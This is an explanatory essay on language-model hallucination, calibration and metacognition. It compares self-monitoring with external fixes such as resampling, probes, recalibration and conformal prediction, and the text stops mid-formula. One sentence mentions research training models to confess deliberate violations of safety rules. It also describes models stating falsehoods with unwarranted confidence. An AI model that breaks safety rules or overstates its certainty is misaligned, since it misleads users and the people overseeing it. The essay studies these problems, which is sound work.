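# Whether language models need metacognition, or whether external systems can supply calibrated uncertainty

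## Confidence, calibration and self-knowledge in language models

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can write a false statement in the same confident tone as a true one, and researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. They disagree about what would make a model's confidence trustworthy. Some think the model has to track its own confidence and the limits of its knowledge, an ability psychologists call metacognition. Others think components outside the model, such as a search engine, a statistical correction or a second model that checks the first, can be enough.

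In a small trial in May 2025, reported in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. Any one of these replies could pass for a fact, but the disagreement among them shows that the model didn't know the date. The model might have noticed this itself and declined to answer. Otherwise, a short script could have asked three times and compared the replies, or someone could have looked the date up.

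### From probabilities to answers

The scatter among those dates comes from the way a model generates text. At each step the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, appends it and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of a whole answer *y* to a question *x*:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

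A language model therefore assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question, but the user sees only one answer drawn from that distribution. If the software always picks the most likely token, the user gets the same answer every time, even when many other answers were almost as probable.

A model can word the same answer in many ways, so its intrinsic uncertainty is the spread over answers that conflict. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) estimates this by drawing 20 further answers to the same question and measuring the fraction that contradict the original. Intrinsic confidence is one minus that fraction. For example, "1961" and "August 4, 1961" agree, while "1962" contradicts both. If we treat the second and third birthday replies as the further answers, both contradict the first, so the confidence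 in 3 July is zero.

Models also give some wrong answers with high certainty. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, report that Qwen3-8B named Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan, with an average probability of 0.987 per token. The capital is Regina; Saskatoon is the province's largest city. Asking again often fails to expose such errors. When Huang and colleagues drew ten new samples for each near-certain error in their instruction-tuned models, 68.4% of the errors came back with the same false name. *HACK* (2025) covers only hallucinations on facts that the models did know, and reports that 9% to 43% of them occurred with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. Huang and colleagues' models have 7 to 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, so their rates may not carry over to the largest systems. The type of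 error matters more than the rates, because even a model that monitored the spread of its own answers perfectly would miss the Saskatoon error.

### Four quantities that come apart

Intrinsic uncertainty is a property of the model's output distribution. Stated confidence is what the text expresses, whether through "I'm fairly sure", "90%", or a flat assertion. Accuracy is how well the answers match the facts, and an outside estimate of accuracy is another component's guess at that match. People easily confuse these four, and much of the disagreement over whether models "know what they know" comes from measuring one and drawing conclusions about another.

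In 2024 experiments, Yona and colleagues found that language models' answers conveyed much more confidence than the models intrinsically had. Under an ordinary prompt, answers from the Gemini and GPT models they tested contained no expressions of uncertainty, although even the most confident model averaged only about 0.8 in intrinsic confidence on a set of questions about obscure entities. Faithful uncertainty means that the confidence expressed in each answer matches the model's intrinsic confidence in that answer.

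A model's wording is a poor guide to its accuracy. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin et al., 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once with its main referent removed. The models hedged more often when wrong (24.7% of answers) than when right (11.1%), but a user who relied on hedges to tell right answers from wrong ones would have done little better than chance. The system prompt asked for accurate and concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. Asking models to rate their confidence numerically does not solve the problem. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), frontier models from six laboratories routinely rated their confidence at 90 to 100 on a 100-point scale but were right far less often than that.

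Confidence estimates from outside the model can also be poorly calibrated. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) had models detect other models' hallucinations and measured how well the judges' confidence tracked whether their verdicts were correct. Every judge's confidence carried some information about correctness, but the judges were overconfident overall. One comparison model, gpt-6-sol, gave 88% of its verdicts a confidence of at least 0.9, and those verdicts included 69% of its mistakes.

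### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two senses. The first is calibration, which means that among answers given confidence *p*, a share *p* is correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

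$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Discrimination is the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

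Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Three ways of scoring its answers show that its result on one measure barely limits its result on the other.

| Score | Confidence assigned | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two-level | 80% on five answers (four right), 40% on the other five (two right) | 0 | 0.71 |
| Inflated | 99% on the six right answers, 90% on the four wrong ones | 0.37 | 1.0 |

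The constant score is an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026). It is perfectly calibrated but does not separate right answers from wrong ones. The two-level score is just as well calibrated and somewhat useful, because withholding the 40% answers would cut the system's errors from four to one, though it would also lose two right answers. The inflated score has a very high ECE, but a cutoff at 95% removes every error and keeps every right answer.

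An outsider can repair the inflated score more easily than the constant one. With enough graded answers, anyone can learn that the inflated score's "90%" means "wrong" and relabel it without changing the model. Relabelling can't fix the constant score, because it is the same for every answer. Distinguishing between answers would require additional information.

ECE depends on how answers are binned. Putting the 99% and 90% answers in one bin lowers the inflated score's ECE from 0.37 to 0.35. AUROC has a more serious flaw. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, warn that it mixes self-assessment with skill at the task, so a model that only gets better at answering can appear to have improved at self-assessment. A measure from psychology, meta-*d′*, is meant to avoid this problem, but most studies of language models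 report AUROC, so their comparisons between models of very different accuracy deserve some suspicion.

### Metacognition in people and in models

Steyvers and Peters define metacognition as the capacity to monitor, assess and regulate one's own cognitive processes. This involves both monitoring and control, a distinction that *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) traces to the psychologists Nelson and Narens. Monitoring produces an estimate, such as a student's sense that they haven't understood a chapter. Control acts on that estimate, as when the student rereads the chapter. For a language model, control could mean hedging, declining to answer, searching or trying again.

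Steyvers and Peters distinguish implicit measures of a model's confidence, which researchers compute from token probabilities or agreement among samples, from explicit ones, which the model states in words or numbers. The implicit measures are generally better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Steyvers and Peters compare this evidence to work on rats, which wait longer for a food reward after a decision they are more likely to have got right. In their view, however, the real test of metacognition is explicit, because an implicit measure requires an external observer to infer the confidence. Someone who cares only about reliable output could reply that it doesn't matter whether the model or an observer makes that inference.

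Steyvers and Peters find parallels between language models and people. According to one theory, people feel confident when the candidate answers they generate internally agree, which is close to what resampling measures in a model. Both people and models tend to be overconfident. Fine-tuning can improve both calibration and discrimination in models, whereas feedback improves people's calibration but has shown no effect on their discrimination. The gains in models do not always transfer between tasks. Training a model to state its confidence in one answer as a number does not make it better at picking which of two questions it is more likely to get right. Many researchers think human confidence depends on a second-order representation, a separate evaluation of the first-order thinking. Steyvers and Peters suspect that models differ here and may not form such a representation unless prompted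 to.

The dispute over calibrated uncertainty does not depend on whether language models are conscious, so metacognition can be defined functionally, by what causes a model's reports about itself. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a lightweight standard of this kind, under which a self-report counts as introspective if the internal state it describes helped to cause it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard. The report must be accurate and depend causally on the state, the state's influence must not run through text the model has already written, and the model must register the fact about its own state before putting it into words. If a model describes itself as a transformer because its training data included that sentence, the report is accurate but fails the causal test.

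Confidence can fail in a similar way. A model could learn to hedge whenever a question names an obscure person. Its hedges would often be apt, but any observer who read the question could have placed them equally well. Privileged knowledge is information about the model's correctness that its internal states contain but such an observer cannot recover. The field uses "metacognition" more loosely. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) find no agreed definition for language models and note that many papers apply the word to any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its output.

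### What an external layer has access to

An external layer is any component outside the model's weights that estimates, checks or adjusts confidence. These layers differ most in the information available to them.

Some methods read the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it computes. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from those numbers whether an answer is correct. Activations can contain information that the answer does not. In the Saskatchewan case, Huang and colleagues found that Regina ranked second among the candidate tokens at the sixteenth layer but had fallen to fourteenth by the next-to-last layer. That is only one example, and when they compared many confident errors with confident correct answers, the two looked much alike through the intermediate layers. Reading activations also requires access to the model's internals,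 and many commercial services withhold even the output probabilities. The service that Sadi and colleagues used returned those fields empty.

Comparing repeated samples requires no such access. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version on four frontier models. Each model generated two independent answers, checked whether they agreed, and abstained if they did not. This reduced both errors and correct answers on a set of 4,326 factual questions. The method would very likely catch the birthday error but would probably miss the Saskatoon one.

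An external layer may instead have access only to the final text. A second model given a question and an answer cannot determine whether a confidently worded sentence came from a flat or a sharp probability distribution, so it relies on the wording and what it learned in its own training.

Search engines, databases and calculators can supply evidence that neither model holds, so they are the obvious remedy in the Saskatoon example. But the model still has to use that evidence. When Huang and colleagues gave Mistral-7B passages containing the right answers to questions it had confidently answered wrong, a net 57.3% of the errors disappeared and 32.0% persisted.

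Probes and resampling blur the division between internal and external uncertainty estimates because they are external tools that measure the model's own state. If a resampling script flags a model's answer about a birthday, the information was in the model, but external software read it and decided to abstain. Liu and colleagues classify such cases by where the judgment is made, so they count a probe that steers a model's use of tools as an external intervention rather than the model's own judgment. External measurements can also be used to train a model's own reports. Steyvers and Peters describe fine-tuning that teaches models to state confidence in line with their consistency across samples.

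### What "need" can mean

The claim that models need metacognition is at least three claims, and they do not stand or fall together.

The claim that language models need metacognition is false if it means only that calibrated output requires metacognition. If a model is right 60% of the time, a wrapper that prints "60%" under every answer produces calibrated output. The claim is interesting only if the confidence scores must also discriminate between right and wrong answers. It is then an empirical question whether an external system can rank a model's answers by their likelihood of being right as well as the model can.

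Language models may need metacognition in the sense that honest output requires it. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines honesty as self-knowledge together with self-expression, the faithful statement of what the model knows. By that standard, an external system that adds confidence estimates does not make the model more honest, however good the estimates are. A false answer stated firmly can still be faithful if the model's distribution favors it just as firmly, and Yona, Geva and Matias call such cases "honest mistakes". Defenders of external systems can object that people deal with whole systems, and that a system which samples its own model and shows the spread of answers is reporting its state truthfully. Whether that is enough depends on whether honesty is required of the model or of the whole product.

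The claim that language models need metacognition may instead mean that they need it to make good decisions, such as whether to answer a question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points and declining earns 0, then answering with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive only when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). At a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports how two of the company's models did on a factual test. The older o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. With no penalty for errors, o4-mini scores 24 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22. With a penalty of 1, their scores are −51 and −4, both lower than the 0 a model would get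 by declining every question.

The formula works the same wherever *p* comes from, so a probe or a vote among samples can supply it if the estimate is good. Yona, Geva and Matias argue for using the model's own uncertainty in agents, which must decide repeatedly when to search and how far to trust the results. Without it, they argue, the surrounding software has to make those choices by rules of thumb about types of query. A probe or a resampler running at every step could also supply that signal, but the probe needs access to the model's internals, and resampling multiplies the computation.

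## The argument that models must track their own uncertainty

In a position paper of May 2026, Yona, Geva and Matias make the fullest case for building metacognition into language models. They doubt that a model can learn to recognize all of its own errors. If it can't reliably pick out its false answers, they argue, it can avoid them only by withholding many true ones too. They think it would do better to give the answers and convey how sure it is of each.

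The argument concerns short factual questions with one clear answer, which a model must answer without search or other tools. Most are about obscure matters, such as which US television station first showed a certain Canadian reality series. According to the argument, newer models do better on these questions mainly because they have stored more facts, and much less because they have become better at distinguishing questions they can answer correctly from those they can't. The evidence includes a plot of frontier models' results on SimpleQA Verified, a benchmark of such questions. Most of the models answer nearly everything and get many answers wrong. Those that make fewer errors decline more questions, including some they would have answered correctly, and no model combines high accuracy with few errors.

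A plot comparing different models at one moment is weak evidence of what caused gains over time, and incentives could also explain its pattern. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so developers have a reason to train models to guess, whether or not the models can detect their own ignorance. Incentives can explain why a model answers when its confidence is low, but the position paper's argument also depends on the claim that confidence is a poor guide to which answers are wrong.

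### What the impossibility theorems establish

Part of the support for that claim comes from proofs that hallucination is unavoidable. The proofs establish something narrower.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, which nobody could infer from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. Suppose a model learns from *n* documents that state such facts, all of them true. Many true facts will be missing from the documents. A classic estimate due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives the chance that a fresh document would state one of the missing facts: it is close to the share of training facts that appear exactly once. A model that fits the language well must give about that much probability to statements it has never seen. It can't tell the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly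 all of that probability lands on falsehoods. In the simplest version of the result, with at least 99% probability,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of facts that appear once. The last two terms are tiny for large training sets and for facts with many false variants. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

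In this theorem, a model is "calibrated" if it generates each statement about as often as real text contains it, which is different from having confidence that matches its accuracy. A system with well-calibrated confidence scores can therefore escape the bound. Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable. The result applies to models straight after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. It gives no reason to expect errors on facts that appear many times in the training data, so it does not explain why a model would misname the capital of Saskatchewan. Kalai and colleagues extend the bound to cover prompts and "I don't know" replies. They also describe a trivial system that never hallucinates, which answers questions using a database and a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

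Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove a more general theorem with less practical relevance. Their proof lists every model in an enumerable class, at every stage of its training, and every possible question. It defines the right answer to the first question as anything other than the first model's answer, the right answer to the second as anything other than the second model's, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once, and a small change to the construction makes each one wrong infinitely often. However, the proof chooses the right answers specifically to make the models fail, and the theorem doesn't give a failure rate. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily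 small, even if infinitely many errors remain. For example, a model that failed only on prompts longer than a million characters would fail on infinitely many prompts, but few users would ever encounter a failure.

If anything, these theorems support the use of outside help. Xu and colleagues note that their main theorem no longer applies when a model receives information about the truth from a source other than training examples, such as a knowledge base. Kalai and Vempala say that their analysis justifies consulting a database of facts. Neither theorem shows that a model can't detect when it is guessing. In a summary of their work for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues write that a small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has to work out how confident to be. The claim that models are poor at telling their correct answers from their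 errors has to be supported by measurements.

### The price of withholding answers

Yona, Geva and Matias collected published AUROC values for signals meant to separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. On realistic factual questions, most values fall between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy, which measures the spread of meanings across repeated samples, averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. These models are old, so the figures may understate what newer ones can do. The paper also cites an attempt to train models to confess their misbehavior, which worked for deliberate violations of safety rules but did not carry over to hallucinations. It attributes this to a model's inability to report an error that it does not represent.

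To show what an AUROC in this range costs, the team simulated 25,000 answers, 75% of them right. They drew confidence scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, which gave an AUROC of 0.71, and then rescaled the scores so that they were almost perfectly calibrated. Suppose a system answers only when the original score exceeds a cutoff τ. Out of 100 questions it then gives

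$$75\,(1-\tau^{1.8}) \text{ right answers and } 25\,(1-\tau)^{1.3} \text{ wrong ones.}$$

If a system gets 75 of 100 questions right, a cutoff of about 0.7 leaves roughly 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones. The system withholds the other 59 answers, including 39 right ones. This cuts wrong answers from 25% to 5% of all questions, but loses 52% of the correct answers. The paper puts that loss at about 28% for an AUROC of 0.85, and below 5% only for an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

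| AUROC | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | Errors among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 0.71 | 36 | 5 | 39 | 20 | 12% |
| 0.85 | 54 | 5 | 21 | 20 | 8% |
| 0.95 | over 71 | 5 | under 4 | 20 | under 7% |

The last column differs from 5% because the paper's appendix counts errors as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. A user sees only the answers given, and 5 wrong out of 41 is 12%, so "5% errors" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. With the same two distributions, bringing errors down to 5% of the answers given would discard far more right answers, leaving about 2 of the 75. That result depends heavily on the shape of the simulated scores near the top of the scale, so it doesn't predict how a real model would perform.

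Real systems can also do better than the simulation. In the OpenAI comparison by Kalai and colleagues, gpt-5-thinking-mini made far fewer errors than o4-mini and gave almost as many right answers. But gpt-5-thinking-mini was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered. It may also simply know more than o4-mini, so the comparison doesn't show the trade-off between errors and right answers for either model.

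Critics can object that models may encode the truth internally and that better probes will find it. Yona, Geva and Matias consider this worth pursuing but doubt that a single signal of truth covers all obscure facts, because probes trained on some kinds of question have generalized poorly to others.

The calculation holds for any confidence score with the same AUROC, whether the model produces it internally or a script computes it from samples. A script computes semantic entropy, one of the main pieces of evidence. Poor discrimination is therefore an argument against treating abstention as the only response to doubt, not an argument for metacognition over external layers.

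### Hedging instead of abstaining

Suppose a model is 60% confident in each of a batch of answers, and 60% of them are right. A strict rule against errors would suppress the whole batch. Yona, Geva and Matias would instead have the model give the answers and mark them as uncertain. They also propose defining a hallucination as a confident error, so a wrong answer with a suitable hedge would no longer count as one.

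The new definition doesn't remove any errors, so its value depends on what the hedges let a reader do. If the simulated system with the AUROC of 0.71 hedges the 59 answers it would otherwise withhold, readers get 41 plain answers, 88% of them right, and 59 hedged answers, 66% of them right. Compared with abstention, they gain 39 correct answers and 20 wrong ones that carry a warning. They can also set their own cutoff for which answers to trust, instead of the single cutoff that abstention imposes. Someone settling a bet may be happy with a 66% chance of being right, while a pharmacist will look the answer up.

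To be of use, the hedges must vary with the model's confidence in each answer. The position paper measures the match with a score for each response:

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(a) - \mathrm{conf}(a)\bigr|$$

Here *A* is the set of claims in the response and conf(*a*) is the model's intrinsic confidence in a claim. Decisiveness, dec(*a*), is the probability a reader would assign to the claim from its wording alone. Researchers estimate it using a language model as a judge. A model that is nearly always sure could score well by never hedging, so the benchmark version averages the score evenly across levels of confidence. On that version, a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence scores 0.5, and current models typically score 0.5 to 0.7.

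Developers may worry that users prefer decisive answers. According to the paper, though, a hedge can apply to just one date or one line of code, and the proposal does not extend to creative writing.

### Matching words to an internal state

Yona, Geva and Matias argue that faithful hedging is feasible even if error detection is not. Detecting an error requires comparing an answer with the world, whereas hedging faithfully only requires a model to match its words to its own output distribution, which its weights fix completely. If its confidence is 0.6, the model has to detect that and choose suitable words, regardless of how often answers at 0.6 are true.

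This shows that the goal is well defined, but not that a model can reach it while writing a single answer, because intrinsic confidence depends on the answers the model would have given on other attempts. A script can measure this confidence directly by resampling, whereas the model needs some internal way to estimate it without resampling.

Researchers do not yet agree on how to measure the internal confidence that a model's wording should match. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, applied three estimates of this confidence to the same step-by-step reasoning. One combines token probabilities with the model's hidden states, another uses token probabilities alone, and the third resamples each step ten times and counts how many versions agree. On olympiad mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote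 with an average decisiveness of 0.83. Its estimated confidence was 0.76 by the combined method, 0.91 by token probabilities alone and 0.73 by resampling, so its wording was too sure by the first and third estimates and not sure enough by the second. Some of the disagreement comes from scaling, because the score from token probabilities has no natural upper limit and the team divided it by 8 and capped it at 1. But anyone training a model to express its confidence faithfully would have to choose a scale.

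A model might still use each hedge, such as "perhaps", for a consistent level of confidence, even if people use the word differently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence over the sentences that contained it, then used that average to predict the model's confidence on new questions. GPT-5's average error was 0.11 on questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on other datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were lower, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its confidence was nearly the same whichever hedge it used. Most models ranked their expressions of certainty in a fairly stable order across datasets, though much of that stability came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences,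 the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

None of this refutes a claim about what is possible in principle, and Yona, Geva and Matias agree that today's models hedge badly. They also identify an obstacle to training, which is that a fixed set of examples might teach a model to answer "I don't know" to questions it can already answer, or learns to answer later, and so to express more uncertainty than it has.

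Perfect training would still leave consistent errors such as the Saskatoon one, which a faithful model would state without hedging. Under the position paper's definition, "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer again, but the user wants to know whether the answer is true. Judging that from the model's confidence requires a record of how often this model's repeatable answers are right, which can come only from checking answers against the world. Even the simulation relied on such a record, because the team calibrated its scores with labels marking which answers were correct. Yona, Geva and Matias accept this limit. They still count such a mistake as a hallucination, "albeit a faithful one", and leave it to be fixed through better knowledge.

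### Deciding when to search

Yona, Geva and Matias argue that a model with a search engine still needs to track its own uncertainty. Search spares the model from storing every fact, they say, but it creates a control problem, because something must decide when to search and what to believe when a source contradicts the model or another source. Without access to the model's uncertainty, they argue, an agent will search for things the model already knows, skip searches it needs, or accept whatever text comes back. Benchmarks that grade only the final answer don't reveal this weakness while the search tool works, because good results can make up for poor judgment.

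A simple cost calculation makes the role of uncertainty clearer. Let *p* be the chance that the model's own answer is right, *q* the chance that its answer would be right after a search, *V* the value of a right answer and *c* the cost of searching. Searching pays when

$$V(q - p) > c.$$

Suppose an agent has probability *p* of answering correctly without a search and *q* with one. If *q* is 0.9 and a search costs a tenth of what a right answer is worth, the agent should search whenever *p* is below 0.8. The model's uncertainty can supply an estimate of *p*, but it gives little information about *q*, which depends largely on the search engine.

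Yona, Geva and Matias argue that an outside router, a component that decides how to handle each query, would be too crude because it would rely on rules of thumb about types of query. Questions about Einstein's birthday and Adam Kalai's are the same type, but a model may well know only Einstein's. If the model reported its own uncertainty, the surrounding software could be both simpler and more accurate.

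That answer works against a router that uses only the query, but not against one that uses resampling or a probe. A router trained on the model's past mistakes might also do well. The argument shows that good control needs an estimate of *p* for each question, whichever component produces it.

Self-monitoring can also miss errors that a crude rule might catch. An agent that searched only when unsure would not look up the capital of Saskatchewan if it was confident in the wrong answer, while a rule to look up every capital would give it a chance to correct itself. The same problem arises when sources conflict. Yona, Geva and Matias want an agent to weigh what it retrieves against its own beliefs. This would protect its true beliefs from bad sources, but it would also make the agent less likely to accept a good source that corrects a mistake. Tests of search decisions have to count both effects.

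### Whose honesty?

The position paper also presents faithful uncertainty as a form of honesty, because it requires a model to represent its own state accurately. If a model assigns 95% confidence to a claim, but an outside layer that has tracked many such claims labels it "60%", is the system being honest?

One answer is no, because the number doesn't describe the model's state, and a user who reads it as the model's own doubt is misled about the model. The response scores only 0.65 on the faithfulness measure. The mismatch can also show up later, because a model asked to build on the claim may still reason as if the claim were nearly certain.

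On the other view, the reported confidence should match how often the model is right, because the user asked about the world. If claims the model holds with 95% confidence prove right 60% of the time, an honest adviser would report 60%. Reporting 95% would accurately reflect the model's confidence but mislead the user.

Li and colleagues' survey defines honesty as self-knowledge plus self-expression, which supports both sides. Self-expression favors reporting the 95% confidence the model holds. But the survey treats calibration against correctness as a test of self-knowledge, so a model that holds claims at 95% and is right 60% of the time falls short of honesty even if it reports its confidence faithfully. Kalai and Vempala mention a stricter standard, under which a model may be said to lie when it contradicts its training data. The Saskatoon answer is an honest mistake by Yona, Geva and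 Matias's account, but it would probably be a lie by this stricter standard, since the training text surely named Regina many times.

Most of the conflict disappears if the label makes clear whose estimate it is. "The model is sure of this, but answers like it have been right 60% of the time" reports both estimates accurately and is more useful than either alone. But the label doesn't make the model itself more honest, and the model's honesty still matters wherever its answer appears without the label, such as when another program passes it on.

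## What recalibration and statistical guarantees can supply from outside

An external system can produce a label such as "answers like this have been right 60% of the time" with access only to the model's answers. Someone grades a sample of them, groups the graded answers by some score, and calculates the fraction correct in each group. Calibration is a relation between scores and outcomes, so anyone with records of both can create it without knowing how the model works. This is the strongest point in favor of external layers. It also applies to confident errors, whose frequency can be measured from the records even if nothing inside the model distinguishes them from correct answers.

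### Turning scores into frequencies

In post-hoc recalibration, statisticians take a finished model, collect graded answers that it did not train on, and fit a function that turns each raw score into the probability that the answer is right. The main methods differ in the shape of function they allow.

Isotonic regression allows any function that never decreases. Given raw scores $p_i$ and outcomes $y_i$ (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), it picks the step function $f$ that minimizes $\sum_i (f(p_i)-y_i)^2$. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes this as sorting scores into bins whose edges come from the data. Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve instead. It starts from the logit *z*, the raw number that a network computes before converting it to a probability. In the notation of *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019), its output is

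$$\hat p = \sigma(az+b), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

with *a* and *b* chosen to fit the graded answers. Temperature scaling is simpler still, because it divides every logit by a single number *T*. At *T* = 2, a yes-or-no score of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, becomes odds of √19, or about 4.4, to 1, which is 81%. Finding the best temperature takes a fraction of a second, according to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) adds that the method can't reduce accuracy, because the model's top choice stays the same.

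Five graded answers show what recalibration can and can't do.

| Answer | Right? | Original score | Recalibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 99% | 90% |
| 2 | Yes | 97% | 75% |
| 3 | No | 95% | 60% |
| 4 | Yes | 92% | 45% |
| 5 | No | 90% | 30% |

The original scores average 94.6%, although only 60% of the answers are right. The recalibrated scores average 60%, but five answers are too few to check calibration in more detail. The right answer scores higher in five of the six pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so AUROC is 0.83 both before and after recalibration. In the sixth pair, answer 3 is wrong but outscores answer 4, which is right. A strictly increasing function keeps answer 3 above answer 4, no matter how many records are used to fit it.

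Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly, because its flat steps create ties. On these five answers it would assign 100%, 100%, 50%, 50% and 0%, and the tie at 50% would raise AUROC to 0.92. But this uses the same five labels to fit the steps and to evaluate them, so the gain isn't evidence that it would rank new answers better. With a realistic number of answers, the ranking hardly changes. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) recalibrated a predictor trained on records of several models' answers. Its ECE fell from 0.029 to 0.016, and its AUROC stayed at 0.865.

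Temperature scaling can also change how answers to different inputs rank by confidence when there are more than two options. In an example from *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025), a classifier assigns 45% to its top label for one image, with a rival at 40%. For another image, it assigns 40% to its top label, with three rivals at 20% each. At a temperature of 0.3, the top labels' confidences become 59% and 77%, which reverses their order. The new ranking reflects how close the rivals were, which the top score alone doesn't show.

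### Where better ranking has to come from

To rank answer 4 above answer 3, a system has to know something more about them. Information theory gives a way to account for where that knowledge could come from. Let *Y* be whether the answer is right, *T* the question and the text of the answer, *H* the model's internal states, and *E* outside evidence. The mutual information *I*(*Y*; *T*) is the average amount, in bits, by which knowing *T* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. The chain rule splits the total:

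$$I(Y;T,H,E) = I(Y;T) + I(Y;H\mid T) + I(Y;E\mid T,H)$$

The first term is what an observer could learn from reading the question and answer. The second is the model's privileged knowledge, which is what its internal states add for someone who has already read the text. The third is what the world adds to the text and the internal states.

Recalibration doesn't appear in the sum because no function of a score can carry more information about *Y* than the score does. The model in the opening section got six of ten answers right, which leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether each answer is right. The constant score of 60% removes none of it, the two-level score removes 0.12 bits, and the inflated score removes all 0.97, despite its terrible ECE. Records of past answers also contain no information about the current answer, but a predictor can learn from them how *T*, *H* and *E* relate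 to being right.

Taken literally, the second term is zero for any one model, because a network with fixed weights computes its internal states from its input text. An observer with the weights and unlimited computing power could therefore reproduce those states. Real observers usually have neither, so a more useful definition of the term is how much the best practical predictor improves when given *H* as well as *T*.

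The sizes also depend on the order in which the sources arrive. Once someone has looked up the capital of Saskatchewan, the model's internal uncertainty adds nothing, though it might have been valuable before. Where a sound verifier exists, such as a proof checker, *E* can remove the uncertainty that *T* and *H* leave. Outside sources also introduce uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that introspection on the model cannot estimate the uncertainty that comes from noisy tools and changing environments.

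Much of the dispute over metacognition is about how large these terms are. An external checker that reads the text and consults sources loses almost nothing by ignoring the model's internal states if they add little information, but it misses the most easily obtained warning of error if they add a lot.

### A guarantee from 99 examples

Recalibration gives an estimate, which can be inaccurate when it comes from limited records. Conformal prediction turns any confidence score into a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability.

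Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions and we can tolerate missing the right option 10% of the time. We take 99 past questions with known answers. For each one, we score the right option as one minus the probability the model gave it. We sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. For a new question, we return every option that scores at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.92, we return every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 8%.

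The proof is short. Assume that the new question is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that any ordering of the 100 was equally likely. Barring ties, the score of its right option is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The returned set contains the right option exactly when that rank is 90 or lower, which happens with probability 90/100. For *n* examples and an error target α, the threshold is the *k*th smallest score, with

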